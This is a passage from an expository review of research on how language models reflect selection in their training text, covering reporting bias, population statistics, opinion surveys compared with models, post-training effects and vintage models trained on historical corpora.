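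Choosing each object's most frequent colour in the book counts would have been right 36 per cent of the time. The largest models did better, and when given five examples, they agreed more with people than with the text. With those examples, the largest GPT-3 got 82 per cent right for objects with one typical colour, compared with 44 per cent for the counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome this kind of reporting bias.

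Without examples, however, even the largest models' answers still matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Five correct answers in the prompt make it more likely that the document being continued is a list of typical colours rather than a story about an unripe banana. The large models had evidently learned the typical colours, but did not reliably give them when prompted without examples. A different wording, still without examples, also raised the largest GPT-3's score from 56 to 62 per cent.

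Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may simply have remembered more of the text. A children's book or an encyclopedia may state that bananas are yellow, and counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss that. If the larger models did remember more, they still depended on what people had written, and scale would help less with facts that nobody states. That might be why Kamath and colleagues found that scale did so little to improve what caption-trained models learned about space and time.

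### Brakes and explorers

An event can be missing from text because it is too ordinary to mention, rarely happens, or is impossible. A model that learns only from text has to tell these cases apart indirectly.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and the later open model MPT, on 1,215 pairs of sentences that differed only slightly. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", than to an impossible one, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". When both events were possible but one was likelier, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models gave the likelier one a higher probability less consistently, though still more often than chance.

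In most tests of this kind, the possible event is also a typical one, so a model can succeed by recognising what is typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, removed this advantage by comparing impossible events with possible but strange ones, such as "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with the same sentence ending in "explorer". They used 154 sets of sentences in English and 57 in Mandarin, and 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

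When the impossible word was related to the rest of the sentence and the possible one was not, every model tested preferred the possible sentence half the time or less. Larger models did no better. In a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training, although it generally improved on the easier pairs. The sets of sentences were small, and every impossible event involved a lifeless thing doing something only people or animals can do.

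Unlike the banana error, this one seems to come mostly from the models predicting text badly, not from text misrepresenting the world. Writers do mention green bananas more often, so a model that does the same is predicting text well. But hardly anyone writes that a brake issued a parking ticket, and a perfect text predictor would probably rate it as unlikely. With few examples of either event to learn from, the models seem to have relied on which words usually appear together. A current assistant might still answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a ticket.

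### When writers mention race

Writers also leave out what they take for granted about people. One collection of captions describes a white girl as "a little girl in a pink dress" and another child in a pink dress as "an Asian girl". *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) looked for this habit in 20 billion words of online news and then in six models.

In the news text, "Black" came before 1.6 per cent of mentions of "woman", and "white" before 0.48 per cent. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about five to one. If Black and white women appeared in the news in proportion to their numbers, writers would be about 17 times as likely to state the race of a Black woman as that of a white woman. This figure is rough, because the text includes news from other countries and some stories are about race.

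To test the models, the researchers inserted descriptions such as "Asian" or "bisexual" into 28,500 sentences from the web that contained "a person", "a woman" or "a man", and measured how much less predictable each description made the sentence. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on descriptions of race, and Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on descriptions of sexuality and gender identity. For all six models, the descriptions reduced predictability less, on average, in sentences about women than in sentences about men. The gap was especially large for "Asian", which in the news text came before "woman" nearly three times as often as before "man".

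The models had therefore learned some of the circumstances in which writers mention these attributes. They predict text well by doing so, but a model that writes stories will mention the attributes in the same circumstances. The test did not measure the models' estimates of what share of women are Asian, so it can't show whether they are also wrong about the population. Inserting a word also lengthens the sentence, which affects the measure of predictability.

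### Statistics on the American population

If a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and is somewhat overweight asks a chatbot how likely she is to have diabetes, a good answer starts from the share of similar people who have it. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models reproduce such figures. They used ten American datasets on employment and income, health, health-related behaviour, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, degrees, occupations and arrests.

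They made 169 tasks from these. In 75, the model has to give the distribution of an outcome for groups defined by one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, sex, race and income, and always have a yes-or-no outcome.

The researchers questioned the model in two ways. First, they asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" with lettered answers, and read off the probability the model gave to each letter. If it gave 0.01 to the letter for "yes" and 0.03 to the letter for "no", they took its estimate to be 25 per cent. They averaged over different orders of the answers because models may favour a particular letter. Second, they asked the model for the probability itself, with 22 options from 0 to 100 per cent, mostly in bands of five points, and took the middle of the band it rated most likely.

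To score a task, they measured the distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

D = Σ P(x) Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|.

The inner sum runs over the possible answers y, and the outer sum over the groups x, weighted by their share of the population. The score is

100 × max(1 − D / D₀, 0),

where D₀ is the distance for a baseline that knows nothing about the subject. A model also gets full marks if its error is no larger than the sampling error of the survey. For the 75 simpler tasks, the baseline gives every answer the same probability. For the other 94, it is whichever comes closer to the truth: saying 50 per cent for everyone, or giving everyone the more common answer with certainty.

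This makes the test strict for rare outcomes. If 10 per cent of every group has a disease, a baseline that predicts 0 per cent is off by only 10 points. A model that predicts 15 per cent then scores 50. A model that predicts 20 per cent scores zero, as does one that predicts 90 per cent.

The best average scores among the open models were low:

| | One characteristic (75 tasks) | Two to five characteristics (94 tasks) |
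|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of lettered answers | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

Plečko and colleagues also asked two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to state probabilities for 63 of the 94 harder tasks. Both did better than the open models. But giving every group the true population average would have scored 46 on those tasks, and the researchers note that all the models would score close to zero if that were the zero point. Someone who knew the national diabetes rate, but not that diabetes becomes more common with age, would have done about as well as the best models or better. The two closed models date from April 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

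The models did best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations. The exact tables for three of these four sources are online, so a model may have learned the published figures. The researchers checked two of the models for signs that they had memorised the test questions and found none, but a model could have learned a table without being trained on a question about it.

On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero without web search, it scored zero again with it. These tasks were hard, and eight of them were about marijuana use. Nearly half of Americans have tried marijuana, so if the tasks asked about lifetime use, 50 per cent was already a fairly good guess, and a model had to be quite accurate to score above zero. Published tables also may not break the figures down by combinations such as education, sex and race. The result therefore doesn't show whether web search would help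 with simpler questions, such as the national rate of diabetes.

The surveys contain errors too, because some people don't admit to using drugs. All ten datasets are American, so the results also don't show how accurately models describe the populations of countries that appear less often in the training text.

### Why the scores were low

Selection in the training text is one possible reason for these scores, since people write about addiction more readily than about never having tried cocaine. But the models may also have learned the figures and failed to give them in the required form, or been too small to learn so many combinations of characteristics, or post-training may have erased some of what they had learned.

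The best scores almost doubled when the researchers asked for a probability instead of a lettered answer, although the training text had not changed. Low scores from the lettered answers are therefore weak evidence about what the models had learned.

Post-training is unlikely to be the main cause. Plečko and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the 94 harder tasks, and in every model family the post-trained version did at least as well on average. This might be partly because base models have less practice with questions of this kind. Training models to be careful about sex and race doesn't explain much either. Of the 169 tasks, 118 mention sex or race, and most models scored only slightly better on the other 51.

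The researchers also tried training models on representative text. They drew 2,500 people from the drug survey and another 2,500 from one of the health surveys, and had Google's Gemma 3 write a short story about each person. Each story had to mention every fact on a list. One says that Ethan, a 22-year-old bookshop worker, has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin, a fact that an ordinary writer would probably leave out. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B further on these stories.

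The stories didn't consistently improve the models' scores. When asked to state probabilities of drug use by a single characteristic, Llama improved on 6 of 10 tasks and Mistral on 3. Neither model's stated probabilities improved on any task that combined characteristics, in either survey. If selection in text were the only problem, and the models could easily learn rates from individual cases, the stories should have helped more.

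However, 2,500 stories are very little text compared with what the models had already been trained on. If four characteristics divide the population into 200 groups, there are only about a dozen stories per group. The models also had to estimate percentages from stories about individuals. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small amount of representative text doesn't fix the problem, but it doesn't show what a representative pretraining corpus would do.

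The score uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model's estimate was too high or too low, but researchers could check this in the existing answers. A model that has inherited reporting bias should overestimate things that people mention more often when present than when absent, such as drug use, and underestimate unremarkable ones, such as having health insurance. It might still get the differences between groups roughly right, because selection that depends only on the outcome leaves odds ratios unchanged. Random errors or a bias towards one letter would not produce this pattern. For models with public training text, researchers could also count how often the text mentions each outcome for each group and check whether the models' errors follow the counts, as Paik and colleagues did with colours.

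An experiment with an invented population would separate the causes better. Suppose 10 per cent of its members have a made-up disease. One corpus has the same number of biographies per person for the sick and the healthy, and a second has five times as many per person for the sick. The selection formula gives the share of biographies in which the disease appears as 10 per cent in the first corpus and about 36 per cent in the second. Researchers would train models of several sizes on each corpus, keeping everything else the same, then test them before and after post-training and with both ways of asking.

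If models trained on the first corpus put the rate near 10 per cent and those trained on the second put it near 36 per cent, selection would explain the difference. If both groups were wrong by similar amounts and larger models came closer, the likely cause would be limited capacity. If a model wrote new biographies with the disease at the right rate but gave a wrong figure when asked, the error would probably come from the form of the question. Errors that appeared only after post-training would suggest that post-training caused them. Feng and colleagues' experiment with made-up causal claims used a similar method on a smaller scale, so the design is practical. This experiment would show how strongly selection can affect a model's estimates, but only counts from real corpora could show its effect on the models that people use.

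## Models compared with surveys of human populations

A model's estimate of the diabetes rate can be right or wrong, but questions about values have no correct answer, so researchers have to choose whose answers to compare a model's with. They have studied whose views a model gives when the prompt names nobody, how its answers change when the prompt names a group or switches language, and whether simulated people disagree with each other as much as real people do.

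### Whom psychologists study

Most of what psychologists have published about people in general comes from studies of a small part of humanity. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised the field for treating results from North American undergraduates as universal, and coined the term WEIRD for the rich, educated Western populations that such students come from. They cited a count in which 96 per cent of the participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries. These countries have about 12 per cent of the world's population, according to *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*. By the odds form of the selection formula, someone living in one of them was about 176 times as likely to take part in a study in those journals as someone living elsewhere.

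A narrow sample does little harm if the people in it are typical. But according to *Culture and Attention*, Henrich and his colleagues argued that WEIRD people are outliers, so results from them can't simply be extended to everyone else.

Research on children has changed little since then. Singh, Basnight-Brown and colleagues, in *Ethical and Epistemic Costs of a Lack of Geographical and Cultural Diversity*, recorded where the participants lived in every empirical article that five developmental psychology journals published in 2011 and 2021. The total grew from 410,141 participants in 575 studies to 2.4 million in 756, but most still came from North America and parts of Europe. There were fewest where most of the world's children live. These are general journals, and the researchers expect specialist cross-cultural ones to look very different. A 2026 review of almost 2,700 studies also found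 children from the Global North vastly overrepresented, according to the Max Planck Society's *Who counts in childhood research?*

The articles also tend to leave out who the participants were. Singh and colleagues found that the articles gave, at most, the place of testing as a clue to participants' cultural background. In *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development*, Stengelin (2026) argues that mainstream researchers seldom discuss the culture of the Western communities they study, and that this leads to false ideas of what is typical.

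Some of the articles a model is trained on say "children" when their evidence comes from American children. Naming another country in the prompt helps only if somebody has studied children there. In high-income countries, children in richer households are less likely to be overweight, but in low-income countries they are usually more likely to be. A model that had learned only the first pattern would mislead a health official in Malawi about which children are at risk.

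### Educated writers

Adding more text from poorly covered countries may not make a model representative of their populations, because the people who write it may differ from their compatriots. York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna that used World Values Survey data from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 per cent of the countries, highly educated people's answers were significantly closer to Americans' answers than those of people with little education were. In Russia, for example, people with a degree were much closer to Americans than people with little education, who were very distant. Income and social status did not show the same association.

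White stresses that highly educated people around the world still differ a great deal, although their values have shifted in a Western direction. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* provides similar evidence from a very different field. It compared people's expectations about rhythm in 15 countries and found that university students differed less between countries than other people did. Online participants from different countries also resembled each other and Americans.

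Neither study examined text, but educated people probably write a disproportionate share of it in most countries. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults went to university, and 60 per cent of them value independence above obedience in children, compared with 30 per cent of other adults. The national figure is then 36 per cent. If graduates write four fifths of the country's text and everyone's writing reflects their views, the figure in the text is 54 per cent.

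Reweighting text by education would only partly help, because people who can't read or write leave no text to reweight. Adding Kenyan text to a corpus may therefore change a model's picture of Kenyan opinion less than you would expect from the number of pages added.

### American opinion polls

The usual way to compare a model with a survey comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the lettered answers with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

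Their score takes account of the order of the answers. Moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as one step, and moving from "a great deal" to "not at all" as three. If W is the smallest average number of steps that turns one distribution into the other, and N is the number of possible answers, the score for a question is

1 − W / (N − 1).

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are at opposite extremes.

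Each of the 60 groups was closer in its opinions to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models most resembled people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this might be because the models had all learned from similar groups of internet writers. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 or over and widowed people.

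The group each model resembled most overall was also its closest match on only 39 to 62 per cent of topics. Two of the OpenAI models that generally gave liberal answers were closer to conservatives on religion.

### The letter A

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) doubted that language models' survey answers represent any group. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. Americans divide almost evenly by sex, but very few answer yes when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model spread its probability about equally widely across the possible answers to both questions.

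All the models were biased towards the answer labelled A, and the smaller ones often chose it almost regardless of the question. Reversing the order of the answers "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with its answers in many orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave every answer nearly the same probability, regardless of the question or the model's size. The answers of post-trained models varied more between questions, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

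A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to represent some groups better than others. If one group divides 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another divides 90 to 10, the model scores 0.95 out of 1 for its match with the first group and 0.60 for the second, although it has learned nothing about either.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls. Among income groups, people with low incomes had the most evenly divided answers, as did moderates among political groups and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. The answers furthest from an even split came from people aged 65 or over among age groups and widowed people among marital status groups. This explains which groups the base models resembled, without assuming anything about who writes on the internet.

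Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the answers. But if a model's answers have little to do with the question, they will be closest to those of the most evenly divided group, whatever the order. High scores are also weak evidence that a model has learned people's opinions. If the public divides 30, 40, 20 and 10 per cent over four ordered answers, a model that divides its answers evenly scores 0.87. The base models scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with the political and income groups.

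Larger models can be more sensitive to the order of the answers than smaller ones. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested two sizes of Llama 2. Changing the order had an effect of 45.8 on their scale for the model with 13 billion parameters and 24.9 for the one with 7 billion. Typing errors in the questions, which shouldn't change the answers, had an effect of about 12 on the larger model.

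This criticism therefore invalidates the ranking of groups for base models, but not the finding that none of the models reproduced American opinion. The problem may be smaller in current models, since post-training brought models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census. Researchers can also avoid the answer letters by asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer, which gave much better results in the tests on health and employment statistics.

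### Distance from the United States

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied similar measures to about 60 national populations, the models they tested again resembled the populations with the most evenly divided answers. A ranking of countries by this method may therefore reflect how much people in each country disagree.

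*Which Humans?* (2023) provides better evidence for a Western default. Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 responses to each question, and compared the results on 262 variables with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how strongly GPT's average answers correlated with people's across the variables. They compared these correlations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations.

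GPT's answers were less like those of people in nations more culturally distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. A model that always chose the first or the middle answer would not produce this pattern if all the answers were on a common scale. In a separate analysis of overall distance, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay and furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

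These results don't show that Western culture is the reason. GPT's similarity to a nation correlated even more strongly with income per person and with the United Nations' index of human development (0.85 for both). Its correlation with internet use was 0.69. Rich countries tend to have more schooling and more people online, and a comparison of a few dozen countries can't easily separate these causes. GPT also differed from every human population on two of the 20 main dimensions along which the answers varied, so its answers were not typically American even though they were closest to those of Americans.

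Atari and colleagues added two tests that don't use survey answers. In the first, GPT had to pick the two most closely related of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD populations more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. Across 1,100 runs with 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Almost all of the 31 human groups in this comparison had taken the test on a website, so they are also a selected sample.

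In the second test, they asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, as WEIRD people do when they describe themselves. People in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. This test bears fairly directly on what a predictor has learned about people in general, because the prompt was about an average person and did not specify where that person lived.

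Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave the World Values Survey to five models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen, and checked their answers against human rights charters. The answers from Qwen and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, resembled those of WEIRD countries less than the other models' answers, but conflicted with human rights slightly more often, especially on gender equality. Developers may therefore not want a model to adopt any population's views, even if they want it to describe those views accurately. Santurkar and colleagues made a similar point when they warned against treating their score as a target.

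### Prompts that name a group

A model's default answer matters less if users can get the right one by saying whom they want to know about. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues tested whether this works with GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They used the records of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, to write short first-person descriptions with details such as race, age, sex, state, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person had voted.

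For the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, the model's predicted votes correlated at 0.90 or higher with the votes people reported. This shows that different prompts can produce very different answers from the same model. But most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so a description that includes the party makes the vote easy to predict. The predictions were much worse for people who leaned towards neither party.

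Santurkar and colleagues tried a harder test with 22 groups and 500 questions on which Americans strongly disagree. They told the model about the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's. The improvement tended to be similar across groups, so the groups a model represented worst by default mostly remained the worst represented.

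Even these modest gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. For each question, the researchers counted only the one of three prompts that came closest to the group's real answers, and a user who doesn't already know those answers can't tell which prompt that is.

Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a particular country would answer survey questions. Its answers moved towards those of that country's people, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. The stereotypes are unsurprising, because outsiders often write sentences about what people from a country think, while local writers seldom need to say that they are describing their own country. Asking how someone from Pakistan would answer may therefore shift the model's predictions away from text by Pakistanis and towards foreign commentary on Pakistan.

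Translating the question may not avoid this, even though outsiders write less in Urdu than in English. When Durmus and colleagues translated questions into other languages, the answers did not necessarily become more like those of people who speak them. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found something similar using moral questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Their model's answers varied meaningfully between languages, but these differences did not preserve the moral differences between countries. The answers still matched people's views best in WEIRD countries.

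Earlier evidence about corpora suggests some reasons. Much of the text in smaller languages is machine-translated from English, and educated writers probably produce a large share of the rest. Language also doesn't reliably indicate country, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or La Paz, and one in English could come from Lagos.

### Simulated people who agree too much

A simulated population can have the right average opinion and still badly misrepresent how opinions vary within and between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second support a policy. If a model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group, everyone in the first group will support the policy and nobody in the second will. Overall support is still 50 per cent, but disagreement within the groups has disappeared and the gap between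 them has grown from 20 percentage points to 100.

The political scientist James Bisbee and his colleagues found milder versions of these errors in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of participants in the American National Election Studies and rate feelings towards 11 social and political groups from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's average ratings were close to those of real people, but its individual ratings varied less from one simulated person to the next.

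The relationships between characteristics and opinions were less accurate than the averages. Bisbee and his colleagues used regressions to estimate, for example, how much a person's rating of a group changes with age when the other characteristics stay the same. In 48 per cent of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT differed significantly from the one from real people, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. A researcher who found the averages accurate could therefore still have drawn the wrong conclusion about who holds which opinion. Small changes to the prompt also altered the results, as did repeating the same prompt three months later.

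Argyle and her colleagues' success is compatible with this failure. They mostly needed the model to choose between two candidates for people whose party it was given, and the most likely answer in that case is usually right. People with the same characteristics can differ far more in their ratings from 0 to 100. The Pew Research Center's 2026 comparison showed that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023.

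Adding more details to each description would help capture only the disagreement that those details explain. Two women of the same age, party, income and religion can still disagree about immigration because of an experience one of them had that no survey recorded. To represent both, a model given the same description repeatedly has to vary its answers, giving each one as often as people who fit that description do. Training the model further on survey answers can bring it closer to those proportions.

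### What post-training selects

A base model learns from people who write. In post-training, annotators also influence its answers. Companies pay them to compare responses and give them rules about what a good one looks like. The table shows how closely two of the OpenAI models tested by Santurkar and colleagues matched several groups.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Difference |
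|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The post-trained model matched every group less well. The gap was about twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones, so the post-trained model was relatively closer to liberals. It was also relatively closer to people with high incomes. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could result from the models' tendency to choose certain answer letters and positions.

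The lower scores come partly from a loss of variety in the answers. For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to one answer, and it put approval of Joe Biden at over 99 per cent. To test whether the model was giving some group's most common view, Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated the share of each group's most common answers and compared the model's answers with the results. On contentious topics, the model came close to the exaggerated versions of liberals' and moderates' views. A comparison of only the most common answers would have suggested that it represented Democrats very well.

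Annotators' preferences could produce this near-unanimity even if they were mild. Let r(y) be the score of response y in reinforcement learning, and β the strength of the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of two responses y and y′ are

P(y | x) / P(y′ | x) = [P₀(y | x) / P₀(y′ | x)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)] / β),

where P₀ is the probability before this training. This has the same form as the selection formula, with the scores in place of the recording rates.

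Suppose a model initially gives 55 per cent to approving of a president and 45 per cent to disapproving, and annotators' ratings make approval score 4β higher. The odds of approval are then multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 98.5 per cent. When β is small, a slight preference among annotators is enough to cause this shift.

The annotators were not a random sample of Americans. Those in OpenAI's report on an early post-trained model were mostly young white or Southeast Asian people with college degrees, and almost none were 65 or over. These demographics fit the groups that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that the data behind the released models are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same people shaped them. AI21's post-trained model behaved much like the base models, so the effect of post-training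 depends on how a particular company does it.

Company policy also influences which opinions a model expresses. Developers often train assistants to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet the models in this study refused to answer as little as 1 to 2 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice format may bypass training that works in conversation. Other researchers have found that a post-trained model's most probable letter often doesn't match the answer it writes out. A survey of lettered answers may therefore describe opinions that few chatbot users see.

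Rules against offensive output also involve choosing a population, because societies differ in what they consider offensive. Atari and colleagues point out that such rules can also make a model less like real people, who do say hateful things. A company may reasonably accept that in an assistant, but a researcher who wants to predict how people in a town would answer a question about immigrants needs the hostile answers too.

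The large collection of psychology experiments described earlier allowed a cleaner comparison of the same models before and after post-training. Researchers could run a similar test on opinions by giving the base and post-trained versions of one model the same survey, averaging over answer orders, and comparing the written answers as well as the multiple-choice letters.

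## Models trained on the text of past periods

Because nobody can survey the people of 1860, some researchers instead train vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, and question those. They can't use ordinary web corpora such as C4 and its successors, which consist mostly of recent pages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest vintage models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller English model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a Polish model, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one for Classical Chinese.

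| Model | Language | Period | Training text | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | one collection of Harvard library books (97.7%) |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | one digital library in Kraków (78.6%) |
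| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | to 1840 | 1.28 billion characters | two open collections of transcribed books |

### What libraries kept and scanned

An experience from 1860 had to pass through more stages than a web page to reach one of these corpora. Someone had to be able to write about it, a publisher had to think it worth printing, and a library had to acquire a copy and keep it. Much later, someone had to scan that copy, and software had to convert the images to text. A bishop's sermon might pass every stage, but a farm servant's letter to her sister, if she could write one, was usually never printed.

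Copyright limits how recent the training text can be. Levine and colleagues included text only up to the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works published by then. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chronologic* that public-domain text is most plentiful for the hundred years before 1930, because publishing grew throughout that period. TypewriterLM's corpus starts in 1700, but most of its text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its information about life in 1710 may come largely from people writing a century later.

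The corpus also depends heavily on Harvard's purchases. Harvard's collection leans towards American publications, and most of the rest of the corpus is British. Court proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up 0.07 per cent of the corpus, and Harvard's books contribute about 1,350 times as many tokens.

Some gaps have trivial causes. Poland's National Library holds the best collection of Polish newspapers from the period, but its server required a login when Kocur was collecting text in the summer of 2026, so the corpus has none of them. By November anyone could download the same text. The Classical Chinese files carry no dates, and Liu left out 825 books that he could not date. He acknowledges that this biases the corpus against poorly documented genres. Official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious canons, which scholars have catalogued well, make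 up more of the corpus as a result.

### Scanning errors and later facts

Most of the English and Polish text comes from optical character recognition (OCR), in which software reads the letters in a scanned image. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With equal computation, a model trained on ordinary OCR output achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning up the OCR text with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer OCR systems built on vision-language models misread fewer letters but sometimes insert modern facts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that talkie's developers kept to conventional software for this reason.

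Scanning errors also create a selection effect, because conventional software works best on clean scans and simple layouts. A well-printed book therefore ends up with fewer errors than a crowded newspaper page. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages of the Polish corpus by hand and found that 11 were nearly perfect, with errors in 0.68 per cent of characters. The other nine were beyond repair, mostly because the software had mixed up lines from neighbouring columns or articles. Because the sample is so small, the true share of ruined text could easily be a quarter or two thirds.

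Cleaning also removed some everyday detail. One of Kocur's rules deleted lines with too few alphabetic words, to get rid of failed scans. It removed 9.9 per cent of the lines but 52 per cent of the digits, thinning out tables and price lists. The cleaned text therefore gives a model less information about the price of bread than the original newspapers contained.

Text from after the chosen date also gets into the training data, because catalogues misdate it or because old books carry modern introductions. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that catalogues often date a journal by the year it began, so their filter had let in much later volumes. They traced TypewriterLM's information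 about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this mistake.

The measured leakage is small. When Luo and colleagues questioned the chat version of talkie about events listed on Wikipedia, it showed real knowledge of 53.3 per cent of those up to 1930 and 0.9 per cent of later ones. However, they asked only about events that a modern model already knew, so these results cover only what people still remember. The figures don't show whether talkie knows about a scandal that filled the newspapers for a month in 1884 but that everyone has since forgotten. Leakage of later attitudes is also harder to detect than leakage of later facts.

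### Missing years before the cut-off

Removing everything written after a date also removes much of what people wrote about the years just before it. Liu's model shows this most clearly, although his first attempt failed because he misdated books. He dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century because Liang is also the name of a dynasty. The corpus therefore contained twentieth-century material but very little from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644.

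For the second corpus, Liu had a language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters. He then tested the new vintage model on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. For the events of each year, he divided the model's average surprise per character by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, but it had already risen well before 1840, so the model's knowledge of events declines from about 1820.

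The likely reason is that officials compiled the chronicles of each emperor's reign after his death. Those for the reign that began in 1821 date from 1856, too late for the corpus. To check this, Liu trained two smaller models, adding the later chronicles and some other late books to the training data of one. The two models' surprise differed by at most 2 per cent in every decade up to the 1810s, then by 7 per cent in the 1820s and by 10 to 20 per cent from the 1840s on.

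Biographies appear with the same delay. Liu asked the model to pick each person's courtesy name, a formal name that educated adults used, from four options. It was right for 82 per cent of people who had died before 1800, but for only 43 per cent of a group of 40 born between 1760 and 1800. A model trained on text up to 1913 should have little information about people who were young in 1900, including some who later became famous.

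### The year a model assumes

The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release and reports the results in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. He asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, some 70 years before its training text ends. One answer named James Buchanan as the current American president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen concluded that talkie isn't reliably grounded in 1930.

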